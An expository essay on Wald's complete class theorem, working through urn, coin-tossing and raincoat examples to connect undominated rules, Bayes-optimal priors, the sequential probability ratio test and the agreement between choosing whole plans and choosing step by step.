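# Sequential decisions, dynamic consistency and the complete class theorem

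## Undominated rules in a single choice

The complete class theorem is a result in statistical decision theory, which treats drawing conclusions from data as a choice among actions with better and worse consequences. It connects two standards for judging a decision rule. Under the first, a rule is acceptable if no other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in some case. Under the second, a rule is acceptable if it maximises expected utility, the average of its payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the possible truths. Although the first standard does not use probabilities for the truth, the two select nearly the same rules in finite problems. Abraham Wald, the statistician who founded statistical decision theory, showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) that, under weak conditions, for any rule that fails the second standard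 there is a rule that meets it and does at least as well in every case.

The basic form of the theorem concerns a single choice. People and organisations mostly make a series of choices and learn between them, and it is not obvious how much of the result carries over to that case.

A decision problem starts with a set of states. A state is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about and cannot influence, such as which disease a patient has. The agent takes an action, and action and state together fix a payoff, a number on a utility scale (where such numbers come from is a dispute of its own). Before acting, the agent may receive an observation, such as a test result. The likelihood of an observation is its probability given a state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible observation, and in each state s a rule d has an expected payoff

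U(d, s) = Σ P(x | s) · u(d(x), s),

where the sum runs over the observations x, P(x | s) is the likelihood and u(d(x), s) is the payoff of the action that d assigns to x.

One rule dominates another if its expected payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in some state. A rule is undominated, or admissible, if no available rule, including random mixtures of rules, dominates it. A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside it is dominated by a rule inside it. A prior assigns probabilities to the states before any observation, and a full-support prior gives every state a probability above zero. A rule is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected utility under some stated prior. The posterior is the prior revised in light of an observation, calculated by multiplying each state's prior probability by the observation's likelihood in that state and rescaling the results to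 sum to one.

*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes, has an example with all of these parts. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls; urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The agent sees one ball drawn from one of the urns and must name the urn. The loss is 10 for wrongly naming urn 2 and 6 for wrongly naming urn 1. A rule names an urn for each of the three colours, so there are eight rules. The table gives their expected losses, so lower is better. The last column follows algebraically from the notes' formula.

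| Name urn 1 on seeing | Expected loss if urn 1 | Expected loss if urn 2 | Bayes-optimal when the prior for urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| no colour | 10 | 0 | 0 to 0.146 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.146 to 0.545 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | never |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | never |
| red or blue | 7 | 4.8 | never |
| red or green | 2 | 3.6 | never |
| blue or green | 1 | 3.6 | 0.545 to 0.706 |
| any colour | 0 | 6 | 0.706 to 1 |

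The "green" rule dominates three of the others (blue, red, and red or blue), and "blue or green" dominates "red or green". These four dominated rules are not optimal under any prior. Each of the remaining four is optimal over part of the range of priors.

With an even prior, the best rule is to name urn 1 only after a green ball, which gives an average loss of 2.1. The agent can find this rule without comparing all eight, by choosing the action with the lower average loss after each observation. After a green ball, the posterior for urn 1 is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 7/9, so the average loss is about 1.3 for naming urn 1 and about 7.8 for naming urn 2. After a blue ball, the posterior is 1/3, and naming urn 2 is better, with an average loss of 3.3 against 4. After a red ball, it is 1/5, and naming urn 2 is again better, at 2 against 4.8. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves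 that when the set of actions is finite, choosing the best action against each posterior gives a rule that is best overall.

### Three actions and a coin

In the urn example, every dominated rule is dominated by a single other rule, but this is not always so. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, has a case with two states, no observation and four actions. Three of the actions each dominate the fourth, which can be left out here. With the states called rain and sun, and payoffs listed in that order, the essay's payoffs for the remaining three are (2, 2) for a safe action, (1, 10) for a bet on sun and (10, 1) for a bet on rain.

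Neither bet dominates the safe action, since each pays only 1 when it loses. But no prior makes the safe action best. If rain has probability p, the bet on rain is worth 1 + 9p and the bet on sun 10 − 9p. These add up to 11, so at least one of them is worth 5.5 or more, compared with 2 for the safe action. The safe action would therefore be a counterexample to the theorem if the agent could not randomize. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in both rain and sun, which dominates the safe action. So does any mixture that gives each bet a probability of at least one ninth.

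Rougier warns that an undominated rule does not necessarily dominate a dominated one. The bet on rain is undominated and the safe action is dominated, but the bet does worse than the safe action in sun. Someone who learns that a rule is dominated therefore knows that some other rule is a sure improvement, but may not know which one.

### From an undominated rule to a prior

Each rule can be drawn as a point, with its expected payoff in rain on the horizontal axis and its expected payoff in sun on the vertical axis. A coin toss between two rules gives a point on the segment between their two points. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. In the example, it is a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1).

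Now take an undominated rule and consider every point that would be an improvement on it, achievable or not. These points fill the quadrant above and to the right of the rule's own point, with that point left out. They too form a convex set, and it has no member in common with the achievable set, because a common member would be an available rule that dominates. Two convex sets that do not overlap have a straight line between them. (With three states the line becomes a plane, and so on upwards.)

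The line has the equation v·x + w·y = c, and the improving points lie on the side where the sum is c or more. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) explain in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* why neither weight can be negative. If v were negative, moving far enough to the right inside the quadrant would push the sum below c. Both weights are therefore zero or more, and they are not both zero, so dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. The line also passes through the undominated point, because there are improving points as close to it as one likes. So no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than the undominated rule. This sum is expected utility with the weights as the prior, so the rule is Bayes-optimal.

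The slope of the line is −v/w, so we can read the prior from the picture. The edge between the two bets has slope −1, which corresponds to an even prior, under which both bets and all their mixtures are worth 5.5. Many lines fit at a corner, and the bet on rain is optimal under every prior that gives rain a probability of at least one half. Choosing that bet therefore reveals very little about the agent's beliefs.

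### States with zero weight

The argument so far allows the separating line to be parallel to an axis. Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, describes two disjoint convex sets that only a horizontal line separates. Here, such a line corresponds to a prior that gives one state zero probability.

A prior that gives some state zero probability can make a dominated rule Bayes-optimal. If we add a fourth action that pays (10, 0), an agent certain of rain values it at 10, the same as the bet on rain. The new action is therefore Bayes-optimal under that prior, even though the bet on rain dominates it. So, with dominance defined as above, the undominated rules are not the same as the rules that are Bayes-optimal for some prior. *On Experiments* (2025) equates the two in its statement of the theorem. *Complete Class* goes straight from the separating line to a full-support prior, a step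 that its proof does not justify. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) are more careful in *Bayes with No Shame*. They derive a prior for each undominated rule and note that it may give some states zero probability.

When there are infinitely many rules, an undominated rule may be optimal only under a prior that gives some state zero weight. Suppose the achievable points fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with the payoff in rain on the horizontal axis and the payoff in sun on the vertical axis. The point (1, 0) is undominated because every other point has a lower payoff in rain. The only line that touches the disc there is vertical, which corresponds to giving sun zero weight. If sun has any positive weight, a point slightly further round the circle does better. The same problem arises with a countable list of rules that consists of (1, 0) and a sequence of points on the circle that approaches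 it from above. Rougier's version of the theorem allows a countable list and claims that every undominated rule is optimal under a positive prior, so it needs to be restricted to finite lists.

When the number of pure rules (those without a coin) is finite, every undominated rule is optimal under some full-support prior. Suppose a vertical line touches the achievable set at an undominated rule, so that the rule has the highest available payoff in rain. Any pure rule that equals it in rain does no better in sun, or it would dominate. Every other pure rule falls short in rain, and because there are finitely many of them, there is a smallest shortfall. If a small enough probability is moved from rain to sun, no gain in sun can make up for that shortfall, so the original rule stays optimal with positive weight on both states. In the top row of the urn table, for example, never naming urn 1 is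 the best rule for an agent certain of urn 2, and it remains the best until the probability of urn 1 reaches 0.146.

For more than two states, the argument uses the cone formed by the rays from the undominated point through all the achievable points. None of these rays is a pure improvement, meaning a direction that raises the payoff in some state and lowers it in none. With finitely many pure rules, the cone contains its boundary, so there is a gap between it and the pure improvements. A plane through this gap gives every state a strictly positive weight. On the disc there is no such gap, because the rays from (1, 0) come arbitrarily close to the vertical, which is a pure improvement in sun.

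If there are finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many pure rules, and the lecture notes show that randomising after each observation achieves nothing beyond what a single lottery over pure rules at the start can achieve. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) credits Wald and Wolfowitz with proving the complete class theorem for this finite case in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951). In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell published a result for compact convex sets, such as the disc. As stated in *ABB theorems* (2024), the result is that every undominated point is a limit of points that are optimal under strictly positive weights. The same paper constructs an infinite-dimensional set for which even this approximation fails.

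The converse, that a rule is undominated if it is Bayes-optimal under a full-support prior, is easier to prove. If another rule dominated it, we could multiply that rule's advantage in each state by the state's probability. No term would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the other rule would have higher expected utility, which contradicts Bayes-optimality. With finitely many states and finitely many pure rules, a rule is therefore undominated exactly when it is Bayes-optimal under some full-support prior. These rules form a complete class, because every dominated rule is dominated by one of them. Among the rules that do at least as well as the dominated rule in every state, one with the highest total payoff across states dominates it and is itself undominated.

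### Payoffs, likelihoods and coins

The theorem requires all rules to share a payoff scale on which averages make sense. It does not require payoffs in rain to be comparable with payoffs in sun, which makes it harder to read the prior as belief. Doubling every payoff in rain, so that the bets pay (2, 10) and (20, 1), leaves every dominance relation unchanged, but the prior at which the two bets tie now gives rain a weight of one third instead of one half. The weights therefore reflect the scale of the payoffs in a state as well as its probability. *Complete Class* also reads the states as people, and the same mathematics then yields weights for people's interests.

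The agent also doesn't need to have a prior in mind. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that an agent who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. This holds even for Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the worst-case expected loss. In the urn problem, the minimax rule is to name urn 1 on green, urn 2 on red, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 on blue. Its expected loss is about 2.2 whichever urn is the true one. The rule is also Bayes-optimal for an agent who gives urn 1 a prior probability of 6/11, but an agent can arrive at it without holding that belief.

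Known likelihoods are a further assumption, which is awkward if the aim is to show why anyone should use probabilities at all. *Complete Class* suggests including observation errors in the state. A state in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer sometimes shows one degree becomes two states, one with the right reading and one with the wrong reading. Every likelihood is then either zero or one. The prior now has to represent everything that the likelihoods did, and dominance requires only that it be positive.

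The agent must also be able to randomise freely, with odds that do not depend on the state. Without randomisation, the safe action at (2, 2) is undominated, but no prior makes it optimal. *Complete Class* treats this assumption as much more central than the likelihoods, and sketches a version in which the outcome of the randomisation is part of the state.

### From actions to plans

In all these cases the agent observes at most once and acts once. A doctor who orders a test, reads the result, starts a treatment and later changes it faces a longer problem. A decision tree represents such a problem as a diagram of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur, with payoffs at the ends. A plan for the tree specifies in advance what to do after every possible history of observations. Each of the eight urn rules is a small plan, and Wald's sequential theory extended the idea to plans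 that also specify when to stop collecting data. A plan has an expected payoff in every state, just as an action does. A finite tree has finitely many pure plans, and the agent can randomize among them at the start. Formally, the theorem therefore applies to plans as it does to actions. But an agent takes an action once, whereas it carries out a plan step by step and could depart from it at any step. This raises the question of whether a plan can be treated as a single action.

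## Wald's sequential problems: when to stop sampling

In Wald's general theory, the agent makes a single choice, of a complete plan, before the first observation. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) calls such a plan a decision function. For every possible record of observations so far, it specifies either a final action or a further set of quantities to observe, and it may use a random device at any stage. A decision function is sequential if the investigation has some chance of running to more than one stage.

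In the simplest sequential problem, the agent takes one observation at a time and, after each, either stops and acts or pays for another. Wald also allowed observations in batches. In farming trials, for example, waiting for each result before starting the next plot would take too long.

In each state, the expected cost of a plan is the expected loss from its final action plus the expected cost of its observations. The definitions of dominance and of a complete class stay the same. Wald illustrates the gain from sequential plans with an example in which an agent must judge from nine noisy measurements whether an unknown quantity is below zero. The agent could instead take four measurements, stop if their average is far enough from zero, and otherwise take the other five. If the threshold for stopping early is high, the agent makes practically no more mistakes than by always taking all nine,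 and the plan costs less on average.

People sampled in stages before there was a general theory of it. Wald mentions a two-sample scheme that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig devised for inspecting manufactured goods, and P. C. Mahalanobis's surveys of the jute crop in Bengal, which used small preliminary samples to design the final one. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* adds that Walter Bartky extended two-stage inspection to many stages in 1943. In the same period, the US Navy was comparing two designs of projectile by firing a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account, in which a Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see long before the end that the remaining rounds were unnecessary. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, wartime statisticians at Columbia University, could not solve the problem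 and took it to Wald. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald designed his sequential test in April 1943. The general theory followed in papers of 1947 and 1949 and the book of 1950.

### A coin at two prices

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent must say which probability is correct. A wrong answer adds a loss of 10, and each toss adds a fixed loss.

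Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Heads and tails cancel, so the posterior depends only on the lead, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. With a lead of two, the odds are 16 to 1 and a verdict for the leading side is wrong with probability 1/17.

| Lead | Probability that the verdict is right | Expected loss from stopping | Chance that another toss extends the lead |
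|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Folding back means solving a decision tree from its last choices to its first. This tree has no last toss, because the lead can return to zero any number of times. But the agent certainly stops at any lead where the expected loss from stopping is less than the price of a toss, so the calculation can start from those leads.

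Let a toss cost 1. At a lead of two the agent stops, since 0.59 is less than 1. At a lead of one, stopping costs 2. Another toss costs 1, then leads with probability 0.68 to a lead of two and with probability 0.32 back to a level score. If V is the expected cost of continuing optimally from a level score, tossing again costs

1 + 0.68 × 0.59 + 0.32V = 1.4 + 0.32V.

This is below 2 only if V is below 1.875. But from a level score the agent either guesses, at a cost of 5, or pays 1 for a toss and then at least 1.4 more, so V is at least 2.4. The agent should therefore stop at a lead of one. The best plan is to toss once and then guess, at an expected cost of 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 5 for guessing without a toss.

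At a price of 0.5, the agent certainly stops at a lead of three. At a lead of two, stopping costs 0.59, while another toss costs 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.15, or about 0.62, before we count the chance that the lead shrinks, so the agent stops here too. At a lead of one, tossing again costs 0.9 + 0.32V, where V is the expected cost from a level score. V is at most 2.5, the cost of tossing once from a level score and then stopping, so tossing again costs at most 1.7 and beats stopping at 2. The agent therefore tosses until one side leads by two. From a level score this costs V = 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.32V, which gives V = 1.4/0.68, or about 2.06.

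Looking only one toss ahead would have given the wrong answer. With a lead of one, a single further toss cannot improve the verdict, because it either confirms the leader or produces a tie. Taking that toss and then stopping would have an expected cost of 2.5, against 2 for stopping at once. The toss is worthwhile because the agent can keep tossing after a tie. If we cap the total number of tosses, so that ordinary folding back applies, the best expected cost before the first toss is 2.5 with a cap of one or two, 2.2 with a cap of three and 2.10 with a cap of five, and it approaches 2.06 as the cap rises.

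Money already spent on tosses plays no part in any of these comparisons because, as the lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) point out, it is gone whatever the agent does next. After a toss, the agent faces the original problem with the posterior in place of the prior.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterised the best plan under very general assumptions about observations and costs, and solved the case of two actions, random sampling and a constant price explicitly. For two states, the recursion in Coleman is

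J(p) = min{ (1 − p)L₀, pL₁, c + E[J(p′)] }.

Here p is the current probability of the first state, and p′ is the posterior after the next observation. J(p) is the lowest expected cost from that point on, and c is the cost of an observation. L₀ is the loss from wrongly declaring the first state, and L₁ is the loss from wrongly declaring the second. The three terms are the expected costs of the agent's three options. J appears on both sides because the agent assumes it will also choose optimally after the next observation. In the coin problem, V is J(0.5).

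### The sequential probability ratio test

In both versions of the coin problem, the agent continues while its posterior is in a middle range and stops once it is confident enough either way. The same is true for any problem with two states and a constant price. The expected cost of any fixed plan is a weighted average of its costs in the two states, so it is a straight line in p. The lowest expected cost of continuing at each p is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave. The cost of stopping with a given verdict is also a straight line, so if that verdict is at least as good as continuing at two values of p, it is at least as good at every value between them. Each verdict therefore has an interval of posteriors that ends at certainty, and the agent continues between the two intervals.

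Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, prove this property in a much more general setting that allows infinitely many actions. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, shows that with two states, the advantage of continuing is greatest where the two verdicts tie and decreases on either side. If an observation is too expensive, the agent doesn't continue anywhere. With the coin, this happens when a toss costs more than 3.

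The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations in one state divided by their probability in the other. Two thresholds for the posterior are therefore equivalent to two thresholds for the likelihood ratio. The sequential probability ratio test continues sampling while the likelihood ratio lies between a number A below 1 and a number B above 1, and decides for one state or the other when the ratio leaves that range. For the coin, the ratio is 4 to the power of heads minus tails, so tossing until one side leads by two is the test with thresholds 1/16 and 16.

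In *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) study coins of this kind, whose two possible biases mirror each other. They prove that, with an even prior and equal losses, for any cost per toss, stopping at some fixed lead is best. They draw a plan as a colouring of a grid, with the number of heads along one side and the number of tails along the other. They then turn any plan into a fixed-lead rule by local changes that do not raise its expected cost (apart from an arbitrarily small increase at the start). In the example, a lead of one is best when a toss costs between about 0.73 and 3, and a lead of two is best when it costs between about 0.23 and 0.73.

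### An optimality theorem without a prior

So far the test is the best plan for an agent with a particular prior and losses. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved a stronger result for independent observations from one of two known distributions. If another test is no more likely to err in either state than a sequential probability ratio test, it needs at least as many observations on average in both states.

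For the coin, the lead-of-two test is wrong with probability 1/17, or 0.0588, whichever coin is the true one, and takes 2.94 tosses on average. A plan that always tosses five times and chooses by majority is wrong with probability 0.0579, so it is only slightly more accurate and takes about two more tosses on average. By the theorem, no test with error probabilities of 1/17 or less can average fewer than 2.94 tosses on either coin.

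*The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result unexpectedly strong, because one might expect to save observations in one state by accepting more in the other. Such a trade could be possible even if the test were undominated.

The statement mentions neither prior probabilities nor losses, yet the proof uses both. Let α₀ and α₁ be a test's error probabilities in the two states, and N₀ and N₁ its expected numbers of observations. For a prior π on the first state, losses w₀ and w₁ and a price c, the expected cost of the test is

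π(w₀α₀ + cN₀) + (1 − π)(w₁α₁ + cN₁).

Given a sequential probability ratio test and any π strictly between 0 and 1, the first and hardest step is to find losses and a cost per observation for which this test has the lowest expected cost of all tests. A rival with no larger error probabilities then has an expected cost at least as high. Since its expected loss from errors is no larger, its expected cost of sampling must be at least as high, so πN₀ + (1 − π)N₁ is at least as large for the rival as for the original test. The same argument works for every π. Letting π approach 1 shows that the rival's N₀ is at least as large as the original test's, and letting π approach 0 shows the same for N₁.

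The losses in the first step must change with the prior, although Pabbaraju and colleagues summarise the proof as if one choice of losses served every prior. With a loss of 10 for a wrong guess and 0.5 for each observation, an agent who is already 99 per cent sure of the coin should guess at once, since the expected loss from guessing is only 0.1. The original proof also had gaps. Skibinsky notes that one must show a candidate rule is certain to end before showing that it is Bayes-optimal. The natural way to show this uses the fact that the rule is a sequential probability ratio test, but Wald and Wolfowitz had derived that fact from its Bayes-optimality. Skibinsky's notes give a proof that avoids this circularity.

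For the coin, the lead-of-two test can be proved optimal without a prior. If the coin is the heads-biased one, each toss raises the expected lead of heads over tails by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An inequality from information theory implies that a test with error probabilities of at most 1/17 must finish with an expected lead of at least 30/17, which takes at least 2.94 tosses on average. The lead-of-two test meets this bound exactly because it always finishes with a lead of exactly two. In most other problems, the last observation pushes the likelihood ratio past its threshold. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the information bound is then too weak to prove the full theorem, which rests on Wald and Wolfowitz's Bayesian argument.

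The optimality theorem is thus no evidence that a good experimenter has a prior. Wald himself saw priors mainly as a mathematical tool. He wrote in the 1950 book that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

### Complete classes of sequential plans

If the number of tosses is capped, the finite complete class theorem applies directly. Without a cap, there are infinitely many plans even for two coins, and most statistical problems also have infinitely many states. Wald's results for these cases need further conditions.

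If tossing adds nothing to the loss, the undominated plans do not form a complete class. Any plan that has some chance of error with each coin is dominated by one that tosses for longer, which is in turn dominated by a longer one still. The only undominated plans are to always answer "heads-biased" or to always answer "tails-biased", and neither of them dominates a plan that learns from the tosses. Tossing for ever would be the limit of the improvements, but it never produces a verdict. Duanmu and Roy (2016) give an even simpler case in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, in which an agent picks a number above 0 and at most 1 and loses that amount. Picking half that number is always better, so every choice is dominated.

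Wald's 1947 paper excluded such cases with strong assumptions. It required the set of states to be compact (roughly, every infinite sequence of states has a subsequence that converges to a state in the set) and losses to vary continuously with the state. Under these conditions, the Bayes-optimal sequential plans form an essentially complete class, meaning that for any other plan, one of them does at least as well in every state.

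Compactness fails in ordinary problems, such as estimating a mean that could be any real number. Wald (1949) therefore weakens the assumptions in the article *Statistical Decision Functions*, which has the same title as his later book. The article drops the continuity of losses. It also drops compactness when the observations are discrete, and otherwise requires only separability, which means roughly that a countable list of states comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Wald concedes that assuming compactness may not be very restrictive in practice, because one can often put bounds on the unknown quantity.

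The book's most general result is that, under very general conditions, the plans that are Bayes-optimal in a wide sense form a complete class. A plan is Bayes-optimal in this sense if, along some sequence of priors, the difference between its expected cost and the lowest possible expected cost shrinks to zero. Plans that are Bayes-optimal for a single prior form a complete class only under further restrictions.

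A rule can be a limit of Bayes-optimal rules without being Bayes-optimal itself. One example arises when an agent measures an unknown mean once, with normally distributed error of variance 1, and its loss is the square of its estimation error. Reporting the measurement itself has an expected loss of 1 whatever the mean is. This rule is undominated, but no prior makes it optimal. Under a normal prior with mean zero and variance K, the best estimate is the measurement multiplied by K/(K + 1), and its expected loss is also K/(K + 1). Reporting the raw measurement therefore has an expected loss 1/(K + 1) above the optimum, and this difference vanishes as K grows.

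Wald, and later Lucien Le Cam and Lawrence Brown, proved that under suitable conditions every undominated rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. Charles Stein disproved the converse by showing that such a limit can be dominated when one estimates several normal means together.

Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, prove that, as long as the agent can randomise, a rule is undominated exactly when it is optimal among the ordinary rules under a prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number, and a branch of logic called nonstandard analysis makes such numbers rigorous. The theorem requires neither compactness nor continuity.

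On the disc of achievable payoffs in the previous section, the point (1, 0) was undominated but optimal only if sun had zero weight. If sun instead has an infinitesimal weight, (1, 0) is still optimal, because moving to any other ordinary point on the circle loses a definite amount in rain and gains only an infinitesimal amount in sun. An agent with this prior acts as if certain of rain and uses the payoff in sun only to break ties, so the infinitesimal weight is rather different from what people usually mean by a degree of belief.

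Duanmu and his co-authors do not state their theorem for sequential plans, but it can cover them. We can treat the entire stream of possible tosses as the observation, and the verdict together with the number of tosses as the action. The available rules are then those in which neither the decision to stop nor the verdict depends on later tosses. Mixing two such rules gives another, and the theorem requires no other structure of the set of rules.

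### What Wald's problems hold fixed

All these results take the list of states and the likelihoods as given. The lead-of-five test for the coin, for example, errs with probability 1/1,025 and takes 8.3 tosses on average with either biased coin, but it takes 25 on average if the coin is fair. Tossing 21 times and going with the majority is slightly more accurate on both biased coins and quicker on the fair one. This is consistent with the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, which compares numbers of observations only in the two states the test was built to distinguish. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) treats minimising the sample size in a third state as a separate problem, known as the modified Kiefer–Weiss problem, with different optimal tests.

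Wald's general theory lets the agent choose which quantities to observe and in what order, but the problem also fixes which observations are available and how much they add to the loss. Observing doesn't change the state, just as tossing a coin doesn't alter its bias, so an agent that stops too early loses only the information it could have gained by continuing. Actions with lasting effects in an unknown environment raise a different problem.

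Dominance and Bayes-optimality compare whole plans by their expected costs at the start. In the coin problem, we found the best plan by working out what the agent should do from each lead onward. Pabbaraju and colleagues reach the same kind of rule by comparing whole plans. The complete class theorem does not explain why the two methods agree, because it places no condition on what the agent will want once the tossing has begun.

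## Choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step

The two methods in the coin problem correspond to two descriptions of a decision tree. In normal form, the tree is a single choice from the list of all its plans. The agent works out what each plan yields in each state, picks one before anything happens, and then just carries it out. In extensive form, the tree is a series of choices, which the agent makes as it reaches them.

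*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) defines both approaches without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. A normal-form solution is a set of plans, any of which the agent may adopt. An extensive-form solution removes some branches at each choice point, but never all of them, and the agent may take any branch that remains. The two solutions agree if the plans the agent can form from the remaining branches are exactly the plans in the normal-form solution.

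Some normal-form solutions can't be reproduced by striking out branches of the decision tree. Suppose an agent will hear one of two forecasts and then choose between two actions, and that it accepts just two plans: do what the forecast suggests, or do the opposite. Both actions must then stay available after both forecasts. But this also allows the two plans that ignore the forecast, and striking out any branch to exclude them would also exclude one of the accepted plans.

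### Buying a forecast

Huntley and Troffaes use the example of a walk in the Lake District. It may rain tomorrow, and the walker can take a raincoat or leave it at home. Taking the coat gives a utility of 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather, and going without gives 5 and 20. The walker can first buy a newspaper with a forecast, which reduces utility by 1. The original example does not give the forecast's accuracy, so we assume it is right 80 per cent of the time in both rain and dry weather.

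There are six plans, two without the newspaper and four with it.

| Plan | Expected payoff in rain | Expected payoff if dry | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast, take the coat | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| No forecast, no coat | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Buy the forecast, always take the coat | 9 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Buy the forecast, never take the coat | 4 | 19 | 11.5 |
| Buy the forecast and follow it | 8 | 18 | 13 |
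| Buy the forecast and do the opposite | 5 | 15 | 10 |

For example, a walker who follows the forecast has the coat in four out of five cases of rain, so the plan's average in rain is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. At even odds of rain, this plan is the best of the six, with an average of 13.

To fold the tree back, the walker starts with the choice that follows each prediction. After a prediction of rain, the posterior for rain is 0.8, so taking the coat is worth 10 and going without is worth 7. After a prediction of dry weather, the posterior for rain is 0.2, so taking the coat is worth 13 and going without is worth 16. The two predictions are equally likely, so buying the newspaper is worth (10 + 16)/2 = 13, and not buying it is worth 12.5. The walker arrives at the same plan and value.

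Three of the six plans are dominated. Each of the others is optimal for a range of prior probabilities of rain: going without the coat or the newspaper at 0.4 or below, following the forecast between 0.4 and 0.6, and simply taking the coat at 0.6 or above.

### Why the forms agree for expected utility

The agreement in the walk is no accident. For an agent that maximises expected utility, Huntley and Troffaes refer to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for the equivalence of the two forms. The core of the argument is an identity. If a plan takes action d(x) after observation x, then

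Σ P(s) Σ P(x | s) · u(d(x), s) = Σ P(x) [ Σ P(s | x) · u(d(x), s) ],

where the sums run over the states s and the observations x. The left side is the normal-form calculation, which takes the plan's expected payoff in each state and weights it by the prior. The right side takes the expected payoff after each observation, using the posterior, and weights it by the probability of the observation. The sides are equal because P(s)P(x | s) and P(x)P(s | x) are both the probability that s and x occur together. The bracket for one observation depends only on the action after that observation. So the agent maximises the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately.

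For longer trees, we repeat this step from the ends backwards to show that folding back assigns to each point the highest expected utility that any plan can achieve from there on. This is true at the ends, where there is nothing left to choose. At a choice point, the best plan takes the best branch and continues in the best way, so its value is the highest of the branch values. At a chance point, a plan's value is the average of what it achieves on each branch. Since the agent can choose its actions on one branch without affecting the others, the highest average it can achieve is the average of the branches' highest values. So if the claim holds at the points directly after a given point, it also holds at that point, and therefore it holds at the start.

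Conversely, a plan that is best at the start stays best at every point it has a positive chance of reaching. If the plan reaches some point with probability q, and another way of continuing from there would be better by g, then switching to it at that point would raise the value of the whole plan by qg. When q is positive, this means the original plan wasn't best at the start. When q is zero, the switch doesn't change the plan's value, so a plan can be best at the start without being best at that point.

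*Sequential Games*, part of a game theory textbook, adds a shortcut for trees of bounded length. It shows that a plan is optimal from every choice point onwards if and only if there is no choice point where changing only the action taken there would improve the plan from that point on.

### Agreement without expected utility

Huntley and Troffaes then drop both probabilities and utilities. Each state includes everything left to chance, such as what the newspaper will predict, so a plan and a state together determine the outcome. They assume only that the agent has a choice function and that the agent's choices do not influence which events occur. Given any finite list of options and any event the agent has learned, the choice function returns the options the agent finds acceptable, and it always returns at least one.

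The agent can apply its choice function to all the plans for a tree, and then look at what the acceptable plans prescribe in a later part of the tree. Or it can treat that part as a separate problem and apply the choice function there. The two procedures agree in every tree, at every point that some acceptable plan can reach, if and only if the choice function has three properties.

- *Conditioning*: if two options have the same outcomes in every state that is still possible, then either both are acceptable or neither is. Once the newspaper has predicted rain, for example, the walker must treat "follow the forecast" and "always take the coat" alike.
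- *Intersection*: if some options drop off the list and at least one acceptable option remains, then the acceptable options on the shorter list are exactly those that were acceptable before and are still there.
- *Mixture*: if all the options have the same outcome unless some event occurs, the agent finds the same ones acceptable as it would after learning that the event has occurred.

Huntley and Troffaes regard conditioning as a technical detail. Intersection is far more restrictive. Using a 1959 result of Kenneth Arrow's, they prove that it is equivalent to requiring that, for each event, the agent ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and accepts those at the top. Mixture is a form of the independence principle, under which an outcome shared by the options should not affect the choice between them.

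An expected-utility maximiser has all three properties if every event has positive probability, because it ranks all options by a number and a payoff that two options share cancels when it compares them. The general proof resembles the one for expected utility. It uses intersection at choice points, where the agent compares the best of each branch, and mixture at chance points, where the agent can settle each branch separately. With these properties, the normal-form solution has a matching extensive-form solution. Peter Hammond had earlier reached very similar conditions by starting from step-by-step choice.

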